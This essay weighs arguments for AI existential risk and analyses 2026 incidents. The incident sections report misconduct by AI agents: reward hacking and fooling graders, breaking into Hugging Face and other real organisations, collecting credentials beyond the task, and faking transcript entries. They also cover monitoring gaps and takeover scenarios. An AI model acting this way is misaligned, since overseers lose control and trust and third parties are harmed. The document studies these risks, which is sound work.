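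MIRI's argument is similar to Carlsmith's, but MIRI expresses far less doubt about each step. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that it will pursue goals, that those goals will be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will be lethal. For the first step, it points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the birth canal limits the size of human brains, while developers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. It also cites Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best players.

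Go is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can practise running an economy that way. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that AI will eventually outperform people at most things, which recent progress has made much easier to believe.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares went through a three-premise version of the argument and gave his own rough figures.

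| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

The gap is widest at the last premise. Soares thinks that a system able to reason deeply enough could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to defeat everyone else combined. His example is a system that designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to make the parts, and lets the machines spread into every human's bloodstream before they kill everyone at once. On this view, only the thinking is in short supply. He also expects the ability to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right does not do 90% of the damage. He writes that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained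 programmers' work that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith found the six-year-olds more persuasive than the machines. Aeroplanes also seem to divide into those that fly and those that don't, but the first ones in 1903 flew only a few hundred feet, and none crossed an ocean until years later. He added that it is harder to describe how a sudden takeover would happen without such machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking.

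His doubt seems justified. Nobody has built anything like Soares's machines, and designing them might take many rounds of laboratory tests that reasoning could not replace. The example may be a bad one, and Soares would say that a superintelligence would think of something better. But that reply assumes that such a method exists, which is not enough to support a 95% probability.

### Losing influence without a takeover

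People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this possibility in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and these institutions may drift away from what people want without anyone deciding they should.

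Each step in handing work to AI might look sensible. A tax office might give AI its routine cases, then the difficult ones, then the drafting of new rules, because the results were better each time. Twenty years later, no official would remember how to do the work, and an elected minister who disliked the results could only turn to another AI system for help.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this route in three stages. People transfer authority to AI, their ability to decide erodes, and they then lose any realistic way to get it back. The paper stresses that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because voters and owners who can still replace a system have not lost control of it. The outcome is existential only if the loss is permanent, and it is hard to say when a bad arrangement has become irreversible. That vagueness makes the argument hard to test and the process hard to notice. The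 process might produce no warning shots. It also does not depend on Carlsmith's fourth premise, so someone who thinks AI will never seek power still has to consider it.

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI will help states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons. In such a case the system does what its user intends, and an AI that obeyed every order would solve misalignment while making misuse easier. Carlsmith leaves misuse out of his calculation, so his 5% estimate doesn't cover all the existential risk from AI.

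### "Machines have no drives"

Critics often object that people who fear AI imagine it has human emotions. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees that machines have no such drives but argues that they could be dangerous anyway. Living things can survive without consciously wanting to, and an AI system that altered its own code to compete for resources could likewise develop a tendency to preserve itself. Instrumental convergence requires even less, since a system could protect itself merely because being switched off would interrupt its task.

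The psychologist Steven Pinker has a better version of the objection. He notes that intelligence doesn't make everybody a conqueror, and that women evolved to be highly intelligent without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that most people don't seek great power because it is hard to get and because they respect moral and legal limits. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system much more capable than people might find many more opportunities to gain power that easily.

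Pinker also attributes human ambition to our evolutionary history, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith partly agrees, because developers can train AI systems against ambition, whereas evolution did not select against it in humans. How well that training works is an empirical question. Carlsmith's argument, however, depends on power being useful, not on AI resembling people.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

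The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the argument moves too quickly from the usefulness of power to a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

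Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, but the usual reasoning supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might be just as unwilling to sacrifice its other goals for power.

Showing that AI systems will be misaligned is also not enough, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad finds no example of goal misgeneralisation close to this severe. Many of the known cases involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect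 keys when its developers wanted it to open chests.

He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Older arguments relied on the assumption that a machine would take such a goal literally, but language models plainly understand that people don't mean it that way.

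Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that, for most possible reward functions, keeping options open is the better policy. Shutdown closes off nearly all options, so most such systems would avoid it. Thorstad raised five challenges to such results in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and his 2026 paper concludes that these results also fail to establish the last claim. Counting possible reward functions is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave, since developers do not choose one at random. Keeping options open is also a much weaker goal than taking control of the world.

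Carlsmith's report already answers the cancer example. GPT-4o's reply shows that the model understands what people want, but the worry is whether a system acts on that understanding. A dangerous system would give the same reply, because it would know which answer people were hoping for. The conversation is therefore weak evidence, though not worthless, since it would have been alarming if the model had endorsed the plan. A better test is whether agents break rules when doing so would help them finish a task.

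Thorstad's bank robbery comparison has a weakness too. Human scruples come from upbringing and evolution, and an AI system will have equivalent ones only if its training provides them, which is the subject of the third premise. Still, Thorstad has found a real gap, and Carlsmith himself names instrumental convergence among the parts of the argument most likely to mislead. The criticism is a reason to lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, but it doesn't establish by how much, since AI systems might still seek total power even if no one has proved that they would.

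### Whether multiplying the steps distorts the answer

Almost any claim looks unlikely when someone divides it into enough steps. Six steps at 90% each give only 53%, and people hesitate to go much above 90% even when they should. When estimating each step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would be strong evidence that people had failed to control them, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

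The superforecasters' answers show a sign of this. Multiplying their figures gives about 0.2%, but when asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they said 1%. Carlsmith also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report for covering only how humanity might run into a catastrophe. Reaching lasting safety may also require many things to go right.

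The method could also overestimate the risk. A detailed story about the future can seem more likely than it is, and Carlsmith admits he generally suspects that such stories turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. A disaster at the fourth step might also frighten governments into acting, making the fifth step less likely.

Carlsmith answers that a person who simply names a probability of extinction still relies on many assumptions but hides them. The best check is to estimate the total both directly and step by step, then look into any difference. A fivefold gap like the superforecasters' matters a great deal to anyone who wants a precise figure, but it does not explain the difference between 1% and Soares's 77%.

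### Whether superintelligence would bring decisive power

Intelligence alone does not give an AI power, because even a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone has bought the materials and built the factory. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect such bottlenecks to slow everything down. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat the measures that protect a country's nuclear forces. Other analysts think spies would soon erode any lead.

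These are mostly objections to the idea that one country could use superintelligence to dominate the others, but they also count against an AI takeover. To overpower everyone, a system would need computers, money, and people or robots to do physical work, and it would have to hide its activities from companies and governments with capable AI of their own. Carlsmith lists most of these obstacles himself and says that going from seeking power to keeping it is far from trivial.

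He replies that humanity could lose control without any single winner. No one person rules the chimpanzees, but humans still control their future. If most of the strongest AI systems had goals that conflicted with ours and also ran most of science and industry, people would be in a weak position even if those systems competed with one another. This argument doesn't require Soares's sudden advantage, but it does require misalignment to be widespread and people to keep handing over control for years after the first signs of trouble. The objection is therefore stronger against the sudden takeover scenario than against the slower ones.

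### Why extinction is harder than disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs its own argument, because even a disaster that killed billions of people would be far from killing everyone. People live on every continent in very different conditions, and some would probably adapt to almost anything. To show that AI would cause extinction, someone has to explain how the harm would start and spread, and then why every attempt to stop it, survive it or recover from it would fail. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. If a model broke into a power station, that would be some evidence that the harm could start, but almost none that every attempt to recover would fail.

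MIRI would answer that accidents leave survivors because nothing hunts them down, while a superintelligence might have reasons to remove the people who could switch it off or build a rival. That would explain why survivors on remote islands might not be safe. But this answer again assumes that the system has decisive power, so it can't independently support that assumption.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on humanity going extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other existential outcomes: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence in which people survive and may even live comfortably. Carlsmith's last two premises concern that loss of influence, and he puts the probability that it would be a catastrophe at 95%.

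The superforecasters gave only a 40% probability that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Someone might doubt that it would be because they expect AI systems to run the world well, or to have experiences and interests that matter as much as ours. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously and says that sharing power with such systems may one day be right, but he objects to their forcing it on people who never chose it. Skill at forecasting does not help much in judging whether a comfortable life without any say in the future would be a catastrophe, because that is a moral question.

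## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: AI agents that attacked systems they were not asked to attack

Carlsmith's argument implies that capable AI systems may gather access and resources that nobody meant them to have. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents did something like this during a test at OpenAI. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to learn how to cheat on the test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but people who have read the same evidence disagree about whether the incident was an early loss of human control or an ordinary failure of computer security.

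### What the agents had to do, and what they did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and nearly all the trouble came from agents stuck on those 198.

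Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, and then found a way onto the internet. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

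The agents gave one another assignments, and some passed on their notes when their time was running out. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and they could have handed in their flags on the first day.

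The models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could see that many agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and one agent's objection stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But over 90% of the agents already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

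### Who noticed, and what damage resulted

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this before it reached another company.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload the internal service; OpenAI closes the known security holes and restarts testing |
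| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police. OpenAI noticed only after agents had attacked its own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

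OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, which never went into use. OpenAI's customers lost no data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 25 July had fully shut down the main model.

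The argument from fire relies on people learning from small failures, so the dates matter. OpenAI did learn something in early July, and closed the security holes it had found. But agents in new tests found others within about a day, because nobody in charge of the response had understood that the agents were working together.

### What the investigators could not find out

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They didn't catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

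OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, and the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer. These did not include how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to OpenAI's own account, attempts to access hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded some of them. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside cause but do not know what it was, so nobody can say how far the agents would have got.

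### Similar incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

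These models had more of an excuse. Their task was to break into a fictional company's network, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. Because of a mistake in setting up the tests, they did have it, and they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Once there were signs that the systems were real, the three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on.
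- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The newest model behaved best, although Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. In July the company called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it put more emphasis on alignment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes it as blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

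A separate case gives the second explanation some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after the testers had deliberately given it access. The Associated Press reports that Meta disclosed a similar case of its own in August.

### An experiment on how cheating spreads

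The July transcripts suggest that agents joined the attack partly because others had, but they cannot prove it, because the agents also had the same training and many had the same impossible tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested the influence of other agents directly. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in a written protocol before running it. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round it played, so there were fewer separate agents.

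Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy that test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most experiments, Vaid also showed agents a record of their teammates' work and varied what it contained. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model he used most.

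| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

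Seeing a single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate of an older model, GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the difference may not hold in other settings.

The copying has two plausible explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may just show an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The labels mattered a lot, which supports the first explanation, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Vaid also checked the internal activity of a small open model for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. The signal was stronger when the record marked the cheat as accepted, but the margins of error overlapped.

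Cheating carried over to new work, but mostly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

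Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. The cheats also harmed nobody, and an agent that will fake a test result may still refuse to break into a company. The study's main lesson is that a model that almost always follows a rule when alone may break it in a group, which developers would miss if they tested only single agents.

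### What this adds to the argument for existential risk

In Carlsmith's terms, the incident bears mostly on the third and fourth premises, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and that some systems will seek power in unintended ways. OpenAI did not want a model that attacked other companies, but its training rewarded related behaviour and produced one. The agents also collected passwords and access well beyond what any single task required, an example of instrumental convergence on real systems rather than in a game of hide-and-seek. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader and 66 as seeking shared access or credentials more broadly.

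Some of the same evidence also counts against the third premise. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Claude Opus 5.5 could have cheated in Vaid's experiments but did not. Current methods can evidently produce safer behaviour, though nobody can yet guarantee it.

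The incident provides little support for the steps after that. The damage was a tiny fraction of the trillion dollars in the fourth premise. As far as anyone can tell, the agents also had no lasting goals. Their projects outlived individual agents because the agents left notes, but the projects were aimed at passing a test, and nothing suggests that the agents would have continued without one. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of those still running waited for it to come back or reported the loss to the others. The incident therefore doesn't refute Thorstad's objection that agents that seek some power to finish a task may be far from seeking all of it.

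The agents' attempts at concealment are more worrying. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes investigators found were small trials. The agents meant to deceive an automated grader and rarely showed interest in deceiving people. But people also rely on those transcripts to find out what agents have done, so a better forgery could mislead them even if the agent did not intend to.

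### A dangerous swarm or a security failure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has drawn the most alarming conclusion of any company leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and argues that they did little damage only because their abilities were limited. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worries that between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to grow if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards. Amodei uses this forecast to argue for slowing AI development.

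Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in a personal essay quoted in Import AI (2026), where she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects a takeover to begin with agents seizing control of the company that made them, and the agents did gain control of some of OpenAI's computers. But nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is, and the second half might be much harder than the first, because agents would have to keep control of a company's computers while its staff tried to unplug them.

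"Fanatically devoted" also seems too strong. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But many of them believed they had already failed or had little time left, so they were giving up very little. In the sample of 100 agents, only 21 gave helping their peers as a reason for joining the attack.

Other observers see mainly a failure of security. Some pointed out that people had switched off guardrails in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic tests, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's own account supports this view. The company had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. On this view, the remedy is to isolate agents properly, monitor them, and act on the first alert. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that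 two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though it accepted that the risk was no longer hypothetical. However, METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

Basic precautions would probably have prevented this attack, as the critics say. But poor security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, and Amodei fears agents that can defeat better precautions. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the message board, would have left about 12, and one agent was enough to start the board.

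A weak point in Amodei's forecast is its assumption that a more capable swarm would be equally misaligned. Companies are now training their models against this behaviour, and Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped. But Anthropic wrote in September that reducing reward hacking and improving monitoring both become harder as models advance. The main disagreement is over whether alignment improves faster than capability, and a single incident is not enough to establish a trend.

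### Evidence that would favour each side

If the security reading is right, incidents should become rarer and milder as companies isolate and monitor their agents, even as the agents become better hackers. The remaining cases should come from tests with the safeguards removed. Amodei's reading would gain support if agents did similar things during ordinary work with the safeguards on, hid their actions from people, or resisted people's attempts to take away their access.

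Waiting to see whether a botnet appears by September 2027 is a poor way to test Amodei's warning, because he said only that a swarm could be capable of creating one, and the warning may lead companies to prevent it. Researchers could learn more by giving a group of agents a sealed copy of a large network and measuring how much of it they can capture and how long they can hold it against human defenders.

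They could also test OpenAI's proposed remedies, such as training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. Vaid's agents had written permission to stop and explain, but most still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, so permission alone is not enough. Training agents to stop may work better. If it does, and the improvement lasts when agents work in large groups on unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence that engineers can fix the problem.

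METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents. If the agents in July attacked only to get a passing score, better tests and fairer scoring should remove most of the reason to attack. If training had instead given them a general habit of acquiring access, that habit should also appear in work unrelated to hacking or tests, such as booking travel or keeping accounts.

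## The warnings of September 2026 and what expert probabilities are worth

Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, and people began to argue about how likely AI was to kill everyone. By late October, several well-known researchers had put the chance at between 10% and 50%, though none of them had calculated it. They know the technology better than almost anyone, so their estimates deserve some weight, but how much depends on what each person was estimating and how accurate such people's forecasts have been in the past.

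### Who said what, and on what grounds

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon gave no probability of his own, but he reported that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under, because researchers who saw the hazards kept working, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. His testimony is useful evidence of what insiders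 think and why they continue, but it doesn't show that they are right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), so his estimate is almost entirely about systems that do not exist yet. Amodei, who runs the company, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

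Hubinger did not say how he had arrived at 10%. His November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, comes closest to explaining it. In it he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and estimates the chances that particular kinds of training will cause a catastrophic problem. Most of these estimates date from early 2024. He lowered his estimate that pretraining alone would produce a system with bad aims from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave like predictors of text. He put the chance that later training would bring out a harmful character, from the many a model can imitate, at 10–15%.

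Hubinger's highest figure, 20% to 25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. This training rewards a system for gaining money and influence, and may turn it into an agent with lasting goals of its own. If the agent then faked good behaviour in training, a possibility Carlsmith also raised, more training would no longer correct its goals. Hubinger wrote that developers had done little of this training so far, so his largest worry also had the least evidence for or against it.

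If the three causes are independent and we take the middle of each range, the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophic problem is about one in three. That figure can't be used to check his 10%, because a catastrophic problem might not kill everyone and the essay gives no time frame.

On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). He added that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, though 1% would be silly, and that the danger might be ten years away or less, according to a Chinese report on the interview (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近*, 2026). His worry is close to instrumental convergence. He fears that an AI system pursuing a harmless goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026).

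Hinton's answer supports Hubinger less than it appears to, because he was reacting to a number somebody else had suggested. He had been giving figures of about 10% since 2023, so he didn't simply borrow it, but his figures have varied with the question. MIRI quotes him as recommending "10%" over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was more than 50%. He said the higher figure was his own impression and the lower one allowed for colleagues who worried less. Both are legitimate to report, but most listeners would not know which one they were hearing.

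Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, went further than either of them in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He said the figure was not meant to be precise. He chose it to convey that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved and may stay so until it is too late to change course.

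Being unsure doesn't make the odds even. Someone just as unsure who considers three outcomes (AI kills everyone, takes power permanently but leaves people alive, or does neither) might start from one in three for each. Irving's estimate therefore depends on his other reasons. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four skills he thinks a system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. He argues that companies already train for abilities very close to these. That makes it more plausible that a system could gain the skills, but leaves open whether it would try to kill everyone and whether people could stop it.

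On 23 October Alex Turner, whose mathematical work on power-seeking Thorstad criticised, put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* quotes him as adding, "It depends on what we do next." That condition applies to all these estimates. If a warning frightens people into acting, the disaster may not happen, and nobody will then be able to tell whether the warning was right.

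### What larger groups have estimated

Newspapers quote the people who say the most striking things. Surveys and forecasting tournaments partly correct for this because the organisers ask many people the same question, including those who would never have posted an answer on X.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers, about 30 of them on AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

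The largest survey took place in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents received different versions of the question about extinction, assigned at random.

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
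| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Advances in AI cause extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |

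The researchers' answers varied widely around these medians. On the first of the 2023 questions, the mean was about 16% and the median 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Hubinger's number is therefore not unusual in his field, although his deadline is much shorter than theirs.

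Newer expert panels have focused less on extinction and more on the developments that could lead to it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In results published that November, the median expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could outperform any software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The median expert also expected AI by 2040 to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, which is well short of "more profound than fire".

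In another survey from 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to seek them out. Either way, the result suggests that "AI expert" shouldn't be treated as a single qualification, since someone can know a great deal about training image classifiers without having thought about Carlsmith's premises.

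The American public seems more worried than most of these experts. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The polling firm, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a Washington think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

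### Why the numbers are so far apart

Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of extinction alone, while respondents to the 2023 survey estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which could leave eight billion people alive. Hubinger and Irving gave figures for everyone dying. An estimate of extinction alone should be lower than one that also includes disempowerment, so their figures are more extreme than a simple comparison with the 2023 medians suggests.

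The period matters even more. A 10% chance over a decade is equivalent to a chance of about 1% a year, if the risk is the same every year:

1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05% a year

The same calculation puts the other estimates on a common scale.

| Estimate | Equivalent chance each year |
|---|---|
| Turner, one in three over ten years | 4.0% |
| Hubinger, 10% over ten years | 1.05% |
| AI researchers in 2023, 5% over 100 years | 0.05% |
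| AI experts in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |

On this scale, Hubinger's minimum is about 27 times the AI experts' median from 2022 and more than 200 times the superforecasters'. But hardly anyone believes that the risk is constant. People who fear superintelligence expect very little danger before it exists and a great deal soon after. Hubinger did not mean that there was a 1% chance of extinction in 2026. A rate of 1.05% a year adds up to a 65% chance over a century, and he probably wouldn't accept that his figure implies this. Some of the difference between his estimate and the older ones may therefore come from when people expect superintelligence to arrive, not how dangerous they think it will be. Irving's figure can't go in the table because he gave no date by which everyone would be dead, only a period of two to ten years in which people's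 choices would decide whether that happens.

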